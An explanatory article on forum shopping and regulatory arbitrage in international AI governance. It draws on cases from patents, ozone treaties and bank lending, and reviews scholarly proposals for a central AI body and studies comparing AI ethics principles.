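# Forum shopping and regulatory arbitrage in international AI governance

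## What forum shopping and regulatory arbitrage are

Forum shopping, in international politics, means choosing, leaving or creating international venues, or playing them off against each other, to get a preferred outcome. Regulatory arbitrage means moving, restructuring or relabelling an activity so that it falls under a more lenient law. Both practices are much older than artificial intelligence (AI). Lawyers speak of forum shopping when a plaintiff seeks the friendliest court, and economists have closely studied regulatory arbitrage by banks. Between 2019 and 2021, a small group of scholars asked whether these practices would weaken the international governance of AI. No single body is responsible for that governance. The OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), several UN agencies, the international standards organisations and a set of arms control talks each handle part of it.

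Forum shopping is choosing between international bodies, usually before a rule exists, in the hope of shaping that rule. A government does this when it takes a proposal on AI testing to the OECD because it expects to lose the argument at the UN. Regulatory arbitrage is choosing among national laws as they stand, as when a company trains its models in a country with weaker law. People often confuse the two because both can leave someone subject to lighter rules. Merging all the international bodies into one would end the government's choice of venue, but the company could still choose between countries unless the new body also made national laws more alike.

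Arbitrage can set off a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules one after another to attract or keep business, though governments may not react this way. Large markets can have the opposite effect, as when EU rules spread abroad because companies adapt to them to sell in the EU (the Brussels effect). Rules can also fail without any forum shopping or arbitrage if there is a governance gap, meaning a problem, an actor or a country that no existing body or rule covers.

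### Regimes and regime complexes

Scholars of international relations use "regime" for the principles, norms, rules and decision procedures around which expectations converge in some area, such as trade or the ozone layer. A regime is therefore wider than any one treaty or organisation. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) builds on this term to define fragmentation and centralisation. Fragmentation is a patchwork of international bodies that work on one issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. Centralisation places the governance of an issue under one umbrella body. Both are matters of degree. The World Trade Organization (WTO) covers most, though not all, of trade governance, while hundreds of separate agreements deal with the environment. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that the terms carry some judgement, since the same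 arrangement can be called "decentralised", which sounds healthy, or "fragmented", which sounds broken.

A regime complex is a set of three or more international regimes that deal with a common issue, whose memberships overlap and whose interactions can cause problems. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the one for climate change, which includes the UN climate convention, a scientific panel, several funds, the World Bank, the G20 and a network of cities. No body in a regime complex has authority over the rest, so it is easy to add a body for a new purpose, or to start with soft law (principles, codes and declarations that state expectations but are not legally binding) while a treaty is out of reach. For the same reason, nobody can stop a dissatisfied state from turning to another body.

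### Four forms, and who can use them

International forum shopping hardly existed before the Second World War because there were too few organisations to shop among. John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos, in *Forum-shifting and Contests of Principles* (2000, online 2020), trace its rise to the decades of American dominance that followed. In its simplest form, a state that faces defeat in one body takes its agenda to another. A state can also abandon a body, as the United States did with UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural organisation. It left partly because it expected the shock to make UNESCO more accommodating, since UNESCO would want its most powerful member and that member's money back.

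The third form is creating a new venue. China launched the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2014, and the BRICS group of emerging economies set up its own development bank the same year; both overlap with the World Bank. Campaigners and sympathetic states similarly moved the landmine ban out of slow UN talks and into a separate treaty. Finally, a state can pursue one agenda in two bodies at once and let them compete for its support.

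Cihon and colleagues credit this list of four to Braithwaite and Drahos, who in fact list moving, abandoning and playing off, but not creation. They also add "forum-blocking", in which a powerful state makes sure that a body never takes up a threatening subject. Their example is UNESCO, where an official told them that copyright was not a priority. Blocking complicates attempts to measure forum shopping because it leaves no move to count.

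States may forum shop to gain more influence over the result, or to quiet critics at home by sending an issue to a body with no enforcement power. *Forum Shopping in the Global Intellectual Property Rights Regime* (De Bièvre and Thomann, 2010) lists the specialisation of government agencies and differences in what actors want among the reasons.

Only some of the actors that want a better venue get one, and the United States led most of the successful shifts. Weaker actors usually try a different approach. *Competition and regime complex architecture*, a study of international bodies in education, argues that powerful states tend to set up direct rivals to an existing institution, while actors with few resources look for a niche it has left open.

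### A small example with invented numbers

Suppose a state wants a rule of strictness 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Venue A will probably settle on 7 and venue B on 3. If we measure the state's dislike of a rule by the rule's distance from its ideal, the dislike is 5 points in A and 1 point in B. Switching from A to B also takes diplomats' time, goodwill and the favours needed to get a subject onto a new agenda. If that burden is *c* points, the state switches when 1 + *c* is less than 5, or when *c* is below 4.

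Suppose *c* is 3. Whether the switch pays then depends on what the other states do.

| What happens | Rule | Distance from 2 | Switching cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state stays in A, and A settles on 7 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The state moves to B, and the others do nothing | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| The state moves to B, and the others follow and pull B up to 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| The others soften A to 5, and the state stays | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

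If the state expects the others to follow it, it does better to stay in A. Its best result comes from threatening to leave without having to do so. To keep it in A, the others must offer a rule below 6. If the state would lose only 1 point by switching, they would have to go below 4. So a state that would lose little by leaving influences the rule even when it stays, and an observer who looks only for departures will miss that influence.

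The others could also let the state leave and adopt the 7 without it, which would give them a strict rule that doesn't bind that state. This suits a state that only wanted light obligations for itself, but not one that wants to change what other governments do. That state needs the others to follow it to the new venue, so it needs something to offer them or threaten them with. The same reasoning would lead a state whose ideal is 9 to look for the strictest venue it can find.

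### Intellectual property: from UNCTAD to WIPO to the WTO

That is roughly what happened with patents and copyright. In the early 1970s developing countries used the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) to question a patent system that they thought kept technology from them. In May 1972 an UNCTAD resolution called for a study of patents and technology transfer, with a view to revising the system later. According to Cihon and colleagues, rich states resisted by pushing the subject towards the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency that administers the main patent treaty, the Paris Convention of 1883. This first shift is less clear-cut than the one that followed, because SUNS (1989), a bulletin on trade and development, described WIPO's talks on revising the Convention as a result of UNCTAD's initiatives, so developing countries had wanted something from WIPO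 too.

Developing countries joined the Paris Convention in large numbers and by the mid-1980s made up two-thirds of its members. They wanted more freedom to use compulsory licensing, in which a government lets someone use a patented invention without the owner's consent. Drahos and Braithwaite (2004) recount in *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?* that the United States came to the first revision conference in 1980 hoping for stronger protection but ended up defending the existing standards, nearly alone. By 1985 the talks had reached a stalemate.

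By then, American companies, led by the drug maker Pfizer, wanted a different venue for patent rules. Pfizer's chief executive, Edmund Pratt, chaired the business committee that advised the US trade representative, and the committee proposed treating patents as a trade matter. The new venue would be the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO, where a code could bind every party and include a dispute settlement procedure. The United States also had leverage over trade that it lacked at WIPO. About 3,000 products from 140 developing countries and territories entered the United States duty-free, and a 1984 law allowed the president to consider how a country treated intellectual property before granting or renewing that benefit.

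Developing countries noticed the change of forum and objected. In November 1988 SUNS printed a protest against having governments "abandon other, more universal, more relevant and more competent fora". A year later, it reported complaints from Brazil and Cuba that WIPO's revision of the Paris Convention now had to wait until the GATT talks were over. South Centre's *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (2025) also records resistance to bringing broad intellectual property rules into the GATT at all.

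They followed anyway. According to GRAIN's *Negotiating IPR between coercion and dialogue*, one reason was that they hoped a multilateral deal would limit "section 301", the American law on trade retaliation, as rich countries' negotiators and the GATT secretariat were telling them it would. More than a hundred ministers signed the resulting TRIPS agreement in April 1994. It set minimum standards for patents, copyright and trade marks, and most countries had to rewrite their laws to meet them.

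The size of the American market does not explain all this on its own, because a state has to organise its market power before it can use it in a new forum. Sell (2010), in *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy*, points out that the market was just as important when the United States failed to get an anti-counterfeiting code in 1979 and failed again at WIPO. She attributes the change to new domestic laws and offices that tied intellectual property to trade policy, and to the coalition formed around them by business groups that had wanted different things.

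Those who lost out under TRIPS also went forum shopping. Helfer's *Regime Shifting* (2004) traces how developing countries and their allies took intellectual property issues to the regimes on biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights, whose members and mandates suited them better. There they questioned existing rules and drafted new ones. TRIPS remained in force, but other regimes now dealt with intellectual property too.

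### HFCs: two treaties at odds

Fragmentation can do damage even when no one is forum shopping. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, governments phased out ozone-destroying chemicals and encouraged hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) as a replacement. HFCs don't deplete ozone, but they are potent greenhouse gases, so a success under one treaty worked against the aims of later climate agreements. No rule required either regime to give way to the other, and the UN Environment Programme had no authority to settle the conflict.

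The parties to the Montreal Protocol dealt with the problem in the Kigali Amendment, which they adopted in 2016 (Cihon and colleagues, who use the example, say 2015), almost thirty years after the Protocol. Countries are carrying out the amendment over a long period. Supporters of centralisation can point to the delay, while opponents can point out that the parties fixed the problem within the ozone regime, without a world environment organisation.

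### What banks do when national rules differ

Evidence on regulatory arbitrage is better because financial flows are recorded. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma (2011) tracked the foreign claims (loans, securities and other assets) that banks from 26 countries held in 120 others between 1996 and 2007. They matched the yearly growth of those claims with three worldwide surveys of bank regulation, controlling for income, distance, language, legal institutions and lasting differences between countries.

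Claims grew by 2.9% a year on average, and differences in regulation had large effects relative to that. A country with the fewest restrictions on what banks may do could expect growth about 2.25 percentage points higher than a country with the most, other things equal. Capital rules, which set how much of its own funds a bank must hold against losses, had a similar effect. Outflows grew about 1 point faster when capital rules at home were one standard deviation stricter, and inflows grew about 0.8 points more slowly when the receiving country's rules were stricter by the same amount.

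A bank that lends more to a lightly regulated country has not necessarily escaped its home country's rules, since those rules generally still cover loans made from head office. Houston and colleagues therefore also looked at where 301 large banks had branches and subsidiaries, and found that banks from stricter countries were more likely to set up in laxer ones. *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (Karolyi and Taboada, 2015) examined 916 cross-border takeovers from 1995 to 2012 and similarly found that buyers tended to come from countries with stronger regulation than their targets' countries. *The Role of Regulatory Arbitrage in U.S. Banks' International Lending Flows* (Temesvary, 2015) studied American banks in 82 countries from 2003 to 2013 and found that they were more likely to enter markets with looser capital and disclosure requirements, and more likely to leave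 markets that restricted their activities more.

So banks do respond to differences in national rules, but they also respond to other things, sometimes more strongly. In Houston and colleagues' analysis of inflows alone, a one-standard-deviation improvement in creditors' legal rights was associated with growth 6 points higher, a much larger effect than that of light regulation. Lax rules also attracted far more money in rich countries with secure property rights than elsewhere, so a government cannot count on attracting banks through deregulation alone.

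The claim that arbitrage leads to a race to the bottom looks weaker still. Houston and colleagues raise the possibility of such a race, but the surveys they use show that most countries tightened their restrictions on bank activities between 1999 and 2006. Braithwaite and Drahos (1999) studied the globalisation of business regulation across many fields and found that races to the bottom and to the top are both common.

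Arbitrage may not even make banking riskier in the country that receives the money. *Cross-Border Bank Flows and Systemic Risk* uses data on 86 countries from 1995 to 2018 and measures risk by how much capital banks would lack in a crisis. Inflows from abroad were associated with lower risk in the receiving country, and the drop was larger when the money came from a country with stricter oversight. One possible explanation is that well-supervised banks keep some of their habits when they operate abroad. None of these studies can fully establish what causes what, because governments also adjust their rules in response to the flows.

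### Can overlapping bodies sort themselves out?

The political scientists Thomas Gehring and Benjamin Faude think the usual picture of forum shopping overlooks states' interest in keeping international bodies effective, as Faude explained in The Governance Post. Many states belong to several overlapping bodies. They may like being able to choose the venue that suits them, but they also rely on those bodies to get things done and lose if the bodies undermine each other. They therefore have reason to consider how their actions in one body affect the others. The bodies also have reason to adjust, because they compete for members' money and attention, and an organisation that duplicates a stronger rival may end up with neither.

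A body can then specialise in what it does better than the others, or write the others' main aims into its own rules. Over time, the overlap and the room for forum shopping shrink, leaving a division of labour that nobody planned. Gehring and Faude expect the most elaborate arrangements where the different bodies' supporters are about equally strong.

Their example continues the patent story after TRIPS, when three organisations that might have fought over medicines took on separate tasks. The World Health Organization (WHO) began to publish reports on what TRIPS meant for public health. WIPO concentrated on helping developing countries put the agreement into national law. The WTO's members adopted the Doha Declaration of 2001, which in Faude's reading puts public health above patent protection.

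This belongs to a wider school of thought that favours polycentric governance, in which many centres act independently and adjust to one another. Its supporters value the chance to try different rules in different places and learn from the results. States can also deliberately help this process. *Ordering global governance complexes*, a historical study of civil aviation, describes how states reduced conflict by merging bodies, dissolving them or changing their mandates.

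The weak point is how slowly this happens. Cihon and colleagues accept that separate trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO, but note that it took decades, with forum shopping and inaction for much of that time. A further difficulty with the patent example is that WHO, WIPO and the WTO divided the work only after the United States and its partners had won the argument over minimum standards, and the division left those standards in place. Gehring and Faude's mechanism depends on states that need all the bodies involved, and a state strong enough to do without one of them has much less reason to support that body.

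## The argument about AI governance made between 2019 and 2021

The first proposals for an international AI body mainly addressed conflicting national laws and neglected problems. Forum shopping entered the discussion only in 2020, and was raised with considerable doubt. The full argument is that having many international bodies leads to lenient venues, conflicting rules and problems that nobody handles. Several groups of scholars contributed parts of this argument, but they disagreed about the remedy.

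### National laws that conflict

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018) proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization. They observed that one country's AI rules affect people in other countries. When governments write those rules separately, the rules tend to conflict, which makes compliance hard for anyone subject to more than one set. They expected the people affected to eventually decide that national law can't solve the problem and press for international rules. Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted to avoid this period of conflict by creating the organisation before national policies diverged, because a government suffers politically when it drops an AI policy it already has.

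To work out how much power it should have, they compared hard and soft law, using a definition by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. Hard law is binding and precise (or a court or agency can make it precise), and a third party has the authority to interpret and enforce it. Law that is weaker in any of these respects counts as soft.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought some considerations favoured a strong organisation. Violations would be hard to detect, and states would have good reasons to cheat, because AI could change their standing relative to one another. Other considerations favoured a weaker one. AI touches on national security, states tend to keep quiet about such technologies, and nobody yet knew which problems the rules would have to address. They concluded that an organisation with powers to legislate, settle disputes and enforce rules would be better suited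 to the job, but that states wouldn't agree to one. They therefore proposed an organisation that would start informally and publish recommendations, guidelines and standards. It might become more formal later, as the GATT did when it became the WTO.

Under this plan, an organisation that can only make recommendations cannot stop a government from choosing lenient rules, and such a government is unlikely to vote to give it more power later. The organisation could still help governments whose rules would otherwise clash by accident, because they would all gain from a common text and have little reason to depart from it.

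By the time Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) revised the proposal, under the same title, the OECD had opened an AI Policy Observatory and UNESCO was drafting a global standard on AI ethics. The Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of a 2018 French and Canadian plan, was about to start work, and a roundtable on AI governance had met twice in Dubai. Erdélyi and Goldsmith now thought that adding another institution would be counterproductive, as long as one of these could take on the role.

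Each candidate had a weakness. The OECD would have to find a way to represent non-member countries. UNESCO's project looked narrower than the OECD's, the Global Partnership had no clear mandate yet, and the roundtable was brand new. Erdélyi and Goldsmith had started from the problems caused by many national laws, but they also wanted an arrangement that would keep these international bodies from competing or duplicating work.

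### Problems that fall between bodies

In February 2019, Kemp, Cihon and colleagues at Cambridge and Oxford sent advice to a UN panel on digital cooperation. In *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, they pointed out that international rules on AI were already taking shape through many bodies and treaties, including the International Maritime Organization, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and the Council of Europe's conventions on cybercrime and personal data. They wrote that many of these efforts were "fragmented in membership and functions".

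A patchwork like this leaves gaps because each body writes rules for its own members on its own subject, and no body is responsible for issues outside those subjects. Kemp and colleagues listed AI-enabled surveillance, cyberwarfare and the use of AI in decision-making as examples. They also asked for steps to make specialised standards support each other, since they thought some specialisation was unavoidable, but they did not discuss forum shopping.

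Their remedy was a dedicated AI regime under the UN. It could be a specialised agency like the World Health Organization, a related organisation like the WTO, or a subsidiary body like the UN Environment Programme. These options are very different. The WTO has a procedure for settling disputes between governments, while the Environment Programme could do little when the ozone and climate treaties conflicted over HFCs.

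Kemp and colleagues held up the UN Environment Programme as a model for an AI coordinator because it had coordinated environmental agreements and helped bring about the 1985 convention on the ozone layer. A year later, three of them used the Programme's lack of authority to illustrate what can go wrong without a central body. Both descriptions are fair, since a coordinator of this kind can start talks on a neglected problem but can't make two treaties consistent.

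### Forum shopping, for better or worse

Those three were Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp. In the conference paper they presented in February 2020, which supplied the definitions of fragmentation and centralisation given earlier, they no longer assumed that AI needed a central body. They reviewed the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements to identify considerations for and against centralisation. Political power and efficient participation favoured it, while the slowness and brittleness of large institutions, and the difficulty of combining strict rules with wide membership, counted against it. They treated forum shopping and policy coordination as a separate group that could count either way, depending on how states design the central body.

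Cihon and colleagues were confident that having many bodies lets actors choose where and how to engage, but less certain about the effects of that choice. Forum shopping might delay, stall or weaken rules on urgent AI problems, but they thought it might also speed up progress, giving the example of campaigners who were frustrated with slow UN talks on autonomous weapons and were threatening to take the subject elsewhere. They wrote that "further work is needed" to find out whether forum shopping would help or hurt overall, so citing them as having shown that fragmentation leads to weak AI rules overstates their claim.

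Pratt (2018), in *Race to the Bottom?*, a general theory of overlapping institutions, argues that the effect of forum shopping depends on how different the institutions are. Where they can substitute for one another, forum shopping will generally reduce the policy changes that states make. The same could happen with AI. A government that wants to show that it takes AI safety seriously can sign any of several declarations, and it may well choose the one that requires least. But signing a declaration on AI ethics won't get its cars approved under a road traffic convention. The number of bodies working on AI is therefore a poor guide to how much harm forum shopping will do, because many of them may offer things that the others can't.

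Cihon and colleagues also saw two sides to coordination. A single body gives states an obvious place to talk and makes conflicting mandates less likely. But separate bodies sometimes adjust to each other without one. For example, several organisations have worked to cut greenhouse gases within their own fields, often at the request of the parties to the UN climate convention.

Two features of AI made Cihon and colleagues wary of counting on this. Rules on computing power or data would affect almost every use of AI, so a body that wrote them would overlap with many others. They also doubted the comparison that supporters of polycentric governance draw with a market, in which international bodies compete and each task goes to the one that does it best. A market works badly when a few buyers can dictate terms, as a few great powers can when they choose among international bodies. The supply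 of computing power and machine learning expertise is also highly concentrated, so an AI body that lost the two or three countries where most of the work happens would govern very little of it.

Cihon and colleagues then objected to the whole debate on the grounds that the main difficulty might be geopolitical, which a new structure wouldn't fix. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the WTO are powerful central institutions, but they had American support and may only have formalized power that already existed. States with a technological lead had broadly opposed a ban on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare, and they would have the same reasons to object if one institution handled both subjects.

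They concluded that a well-designed central body with a coherent set of issues could do good, but that states should beware of locking in a bad one, which might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They also recommended monitoring whether the existing bodies were organising themselves or falling short, since fragmentation was likely to last for some time.

The same three scholars published a journal version, *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020). It makes the same two recommendations and still treats forum shopping as possibly beneficial, but it also applies the trade-offs to the possible development of high-level machine intelligence. In the conference paper, this term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Kemp and colleagues had used a much lower threshold in 2019, the level of an average human on most cognitive tests and economically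 relevant tasks. An institution whose powers began at high-level machine intelligence would therefore start work much earlier under the 2019 definition.

The conference paper's brief remarks on such machines don't settle whether a central body would be better. International law had no clear rules for them, and forum shopping could delay rules that have to be ready in time. Both are reasons to want a body whose mandate firmly covers them. But the machines could also change the risks so quickly that an older institution's mandate would become too narrow. A central body set up to deal with them would need a way to revise its mandate.

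### A coordinator instead of a regulator

*An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* (Wallach and Marchant, 2018) argued for a middle way, a "governance coordinating committee" that would collect information on everyone's AI initiatives and point out "gaps, overlaps, and inconsistencies". Wallach and Marchant compared the committee to an orchestra conductor, who plays none of the instruments. They expected existing organisations to be sensitive about competition and to avoid any committee that seemed likely to take over their ideas and authority.

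Advocates of soft law preferred it because it is quicker to write and revise, and they thought others could give it some force indirectly. The US Federal Trade Commission, for instance, treats a company's failure to keep a public commitment as deceiving consumers. Insurers can make compliance with a code a condition of cover, and funders and journals can refuse work that ignores it. These measures might give an international code more influence than its legal status suggests, but they depend on national agencies and private firms, so the code's effect could vary widely between countries.

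Wendell Wallach also contributed to the proposal for a G20 committee. In *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach (2020) gave the clearest account of why countries' ethical frameworks and regulations for AI contradict each other. They attributed this to differences in culture and political interests, and to competition for leadership in AI. The contradictions add to the tension between states, which makes cooperation harder still. Jelinek and colleagues added that competition "compromises responsibility". This is the closest they come to describing a race to the bottom, but they don't argue that governments would weaken their laws to attract AI companies.

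Jelinek and colleagues also granted that decentralised governance is good at finding problems and solutions that fit local conditions. But they argued that governments were turning back towards the nation state, and that local approaches would stop working without global coordination. The committee would therefore be a "metagovernor" that helps other bodies work together and maps the gaps and conflicts between their rules, without issuing new rules of its own. They rejected a single legal structure with powers of enforcement as neither feasible nor desirable.

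Even this committee was a lot to ask of the G20, which had long resisted reform. Its proponents expected trouble from rivalry between the great powers, and possibly from large businesses keen to keep their informal access to the group. As a fallback, they suggested a voluntary forum that would need no reform. By 2021 the G20 had made no progress towards the committee.

The OECD adopted AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 endorsed them a month later, which extended their reach to China and Russia. The Global Partnership on AI, which started in June 2020 with 15 founding members, adhered to the OECD's principles and placed its secretariat there. A 2021 mapping of the field treated these links as the first signs of consolidation. The emerging regime was still fragmented, with several centres, but it gravitated towards the OECD, whose expertise and principles others had begun to rely on.

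This is some evidence for the hopeful view that separate bodies will organise themselves, and it happened much faster than the convergence of trade agreements in the WTO. But the mapping deliberately focused on who was doing what and only briefly examined the content of the rules, where it found convergence on broad values. The OECD also has no power to regulate AI. Governments may have found its principles easy to support partly because they were not binding, and the mapping raised the possibility that states would pull back once an organisation moved on to binding rules.

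### The steps, and who supplied them

Together, these works contain an argument that none of them makes in full. The right-hand column of the table gives the condition each step depends on.

| Step | Supplied by | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| AI crosses borders, so separately written national rules conflict | Erdélyi and Goldsmith | Some people or companies fall under rules they can't all obey |
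| Bodies with different members and tasks leave some problems to nobody | Kemp and colleagues | No existing body widens its remit to take them up |
| Rivalry and political differences produce contradictory frameworks | Jelinek and colleagues | The frameworks demand incompatible things |
| Many bodies give states and companies a choice of venue | Cihon and colleagues | At least two bodies are able and willing to handle the subject |
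| Some actors use that choice to get lighter rules | Cihon and colleagues, as a possibility | The bodies are close substitutes, and the lighter one counts for something |
| A central body or coordinator would put this right | Erdélyi and Goldsmith, Kemp and colleagues and Jelinek and colleagues; for Cihon and colleagues it depends on design | States grant it enough authority and can't easily go around it |

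A governance gap arises when no body's mandate covers a problem and no body extends its mandate to cover it, whatever anyone intended. Weaker rules depend on more conditions. A lenient venue has to exist, a state has to prefer it and have the power to move there, and the remaining states then have to follow, soften their own rules or carry on without the state that left. The argument can fail at any of these steps, so evidence that AI has many governing bodies supports the worry about gaps much better than the worry about leniency.

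The authors who wanted a new body also disagreed about how much power it should have. Erdélyi and Goldsmith hoped for an organisation that might one day have enforcement powers, while Jelinek and colleagues hoped for a committee that would never have them. The committee might catch a conflict that nobody had noticed, but if a government had deliberately chosen the lenient rule, the committee could only report this.

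### Companies that move between countries

Erdélyi and Goldsmith wrote in 2018 about companies that suffer from differences between national laws because they have to comply with several at once, whereas companies that practise regulatory arbitrage profit from those differences. The idea that AI companies would relocate to countries with lenient laws does not appear in the 2018 proposal, the submission by Kemp and colleagues, or Cihon and colleagues' conference paper.

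Cihon and colleagues discuss companies as participants in international talks. Leading AI firms sent representatives to the OECD's expert group on AI and seemed to give less priority to UN meetings such as the Internet Governance Forum. This is a form of forum shopping that doesn't require a company to relocate. Cihon and colleagues thought it plausible that firms gain some influence this way. International bodies need people who understand the technology, and many of those people work for these firms. If campaign groups can't afford to attend every meeting, there may be nobody to challenge what the firms say.

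The relocation claim has a different history, and was used early on as a reason not to regulate. *Trading Artificial Intelligence* says that Stanford University's hundred-year study of AI, whose first report came out in 2016, advised against premature regulation. According to the paper, one reason was the risk that premature regulation would "drive innovation to less restrictive jurisdictions".

By 2021 people who wanted more governance had a similar worry. *Conceptual and normative approaches to AI governance for a global digital ecosystem* (2021) asks how to prevent "jurisdiction shopping" and ensure that national regulation and international norms support each other. Smuha (2021) took up regulatory competition between countries over AI in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) later addressed arbitrage between AI laws explicitly in *AI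 regulation*, which looked at how countries and companies behave strategically when governments regulate. The basic idea is surely older, since economists had been studying banks in this way for years.

The prediction that AI companies will leave when rules get stricter can support opposite policies. One government may keep its rules light, while another may seek an international agreement so that companies can't avoid strict rules by moving. Both assume that companies can move easily and still sell where they want. If most companies can't, a country can regulate on its own with less fear of losing them, and this reason for an international body becomes much weaker.

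### Monitoring conflict, coordination and gaps

Cihon and colleagues suggested monitoring the existing bodies under three headings. "Conflict" covers how far the principles and rules of different bodies contradict or undermine each other over time. "Coordination" covers how the bodies complement each other, such as through liaison arrangements, joint projects and rules that reinforce one another. "Catalyst" covers whether the bodies organise themselves to fill governance gaps. Cihon and colleagues gave AI-enabled cyberwarfare and high-level machine intelligence as two examples of problems that international law did not clearly cover.

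They proposed several ways of measuring these things. Researchers could survey officials and outside experts. They could also map which bodies cite which others, so that bodies many others cite would appear near the centre of the network and groups that don't cite each other would appear as separate clusters. Finally, they could use language software to take a sentence from each of two documents and classify whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or is unrelated to it. A person would still have to check the results, because two vague sentences can agree even when the governments behind them mean different things.

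The OECD's AI observatory or the UN's board of agency heads could then review the findings regularly, as a basis for deciding whether to centralise further. However, the OECD is one of the bodies under review and might well gain from centralisation, and much the same is true of the UN.

These measures could also miss one kind of failure. Suppose one body writes strict rules for testing AI models and another writes lenient ones. The most important states leave the strict body, its rules fall out of use, and everyone else starts to cite the lenient text. The contradiction is gone, the remaining bodies are working together, and a rule still covers testing. All three measures would look good, although the rules had become weaker. To catch this, a reviewer has to know who could choose between the bodies and what they used that choice for.

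### Four questions for the cases

The monitoring scheme and the discussion of forum shopping together suggest four questions to ask about any area of AI governance:

1. Was there a choice of venue or of law?
2. Did anyone use it to get more lenient treatment?
3. Did rules weaken or conflict, or did a gap remain?
4. Would one body have changed the result?

Forum shopping and regulatory arbitrage both require a real alternative. A second organisation that lists AI in its work programme is not one if it can't take up the subject or if nobody cares what it decides. For companies, a lenient country is an alternative only if they can do business from there without falling under the stricter law anyway.

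Motives are harder to establish. States change venue because another body is faster or has better experts, and campaigners have done it to get stricter rules. The best evidence that an actor sought leniency is that it argued for lighter rules, moved or threatened to move to where it could get them, and then got them. A lenient rule in the new venue proves little by itself, because the old venue might have produced the same one.

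Rules can differ without conflicting. If one country requires companies to keep records of an AI system's decisions for at least one year and another requires at least two, a company can comply with both by keeping them for two. The rules conflict if one country requires two years and the other orders deletion after one, because a company can't comply with both. Overlap between bodies may be costly whether or not their rules conflict.

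Nobody can rerun the negotiations, so any claim that a single body would have changed the result is an estimate. That estimate depends partly on who opposed a stronger rule and whether they would also have had a vote or a veto in the single body. It also depends on whether the separate bodies had already settled the problem between themselves, in which case merging them would have added little.

The older cases on patents, HFCs and banks show how far apart the answers can be.

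| Question | Patents, up to 1994 | HFCs | Bank lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice? | Yes, between WIPO and the GATT | Not one that caused the problem | Yes, between national laws |
| Used for leniency? | No, the United States wanted stricter rules | No | To some extent |
| What happened to the rules? | They became stricter | Two treaties worked against each other | Most countries tightened restrictions on bank activities |
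| Would one body have changed this? | Probably, if the subject had been stuck in WIPO | Perhaps, with authority over both treaties | Only by making national laws more alike |

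## AI principles: did many documents produce conflicting rules?

If having many bodies leads to conflicting rules, the conflict should be easy to find in AI principles, because many organisations wrote them at the same time. After the OECD and the G20 adopted their principles, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a longer text in November 2021. Companies, universities, professional associations and campaign groups published dozens more. Nearly all of these documents are soft law, and a government or company can endorse several or write its own.

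### Ethics shopping

In *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (2019), the philosopher Luciano Floridi wrote that more than 70 new recommendations on AI ethics had appeared in two years. He warned of a "market of principles and values", where a company could look for the principles that best justified what it was already doing. Floridi called this ethics shopping, a term that also appears in the subtitle of Wagner's *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018).

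Ethics shopping is much easier than forum shopping, but a company gains less from it. The United States had to win over other governments to move patents from WIPO to the GATT, and the move produced binding patent rules. A company that prefers a different list of principles only has to publish it, which improves the company's reputation but doesn't exempt it from any law.

Floridi expected ethics shopping to weaken comparison, competition and accountability. If every company has its own list of principles, outsiders can't easily tell whether two companies follow the same ones, or compare how well they do it. He also described the related practices of ethics lobbying, in which companies promote self-regulation to delay or weaken legislation, and ethics dumping, in which an organisation does research abroad that would be unacceptable at home and then imports the results. One of his examples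 of ethics dumping is a company that trains facial recognition software on personal data in a country with weak data protection and then uses the software in the EU. This is regulatory arbitrage, and it would still be possible even if the whole world agreed on one list of principles.

Floridi's remedy for ethics shopping was a clear public standard that everyone could use. He recommended the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an EU expert group had published in April 2019, and disclosed that he was a member of the group. But he also conceded that the documents differed more in wording than in content.

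### What happened when researchers compared the documents

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared 84 documents and found that no ethical principle appeared in all of them, but five appeared in more than half. They collected the documents from link collections, web searches and reference lists until 23 April 2019. One researcher tagged the relevant passages, and two sorted the 1,180 tags that concerned ethical principles into eleven groups.

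*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) sorted the contents of a smaller sample of 36 prominent documents into eight broad themes. The table compares the two sets of results. The figures for Fjeld and colleagues come from a summary in a larger review, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023).

| Principle | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Fjeld and colleagues, 36 documents |
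|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 94% |
| Fairness | 81% | 100% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 97% |
| Avoiding harm, including safety and security | 71% | 81% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% |

The percentages in the right-hand column are higher, perhaps because a broad theme is easier to match than a narrow principle and because well-known documents cover more topics. The same five subjects rank near the top in both studies, even though the teams chose their documents differently.

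Corrêa and colleagues more than doubled the sample, to 200 documents from 37 countries. Each team member coded a share of them, and one person then reviewed all the coding to make it consistent. They identified 17 principles. About 98% of the documents contained non-binding guidelines, and only 2% offered practical tools, such as a questionnaire for developers or software that reduces bias. A 2024 version of their paper, *Worldwide AI Ethics*, describes most of the documents as "superficial and generic" about practical application.

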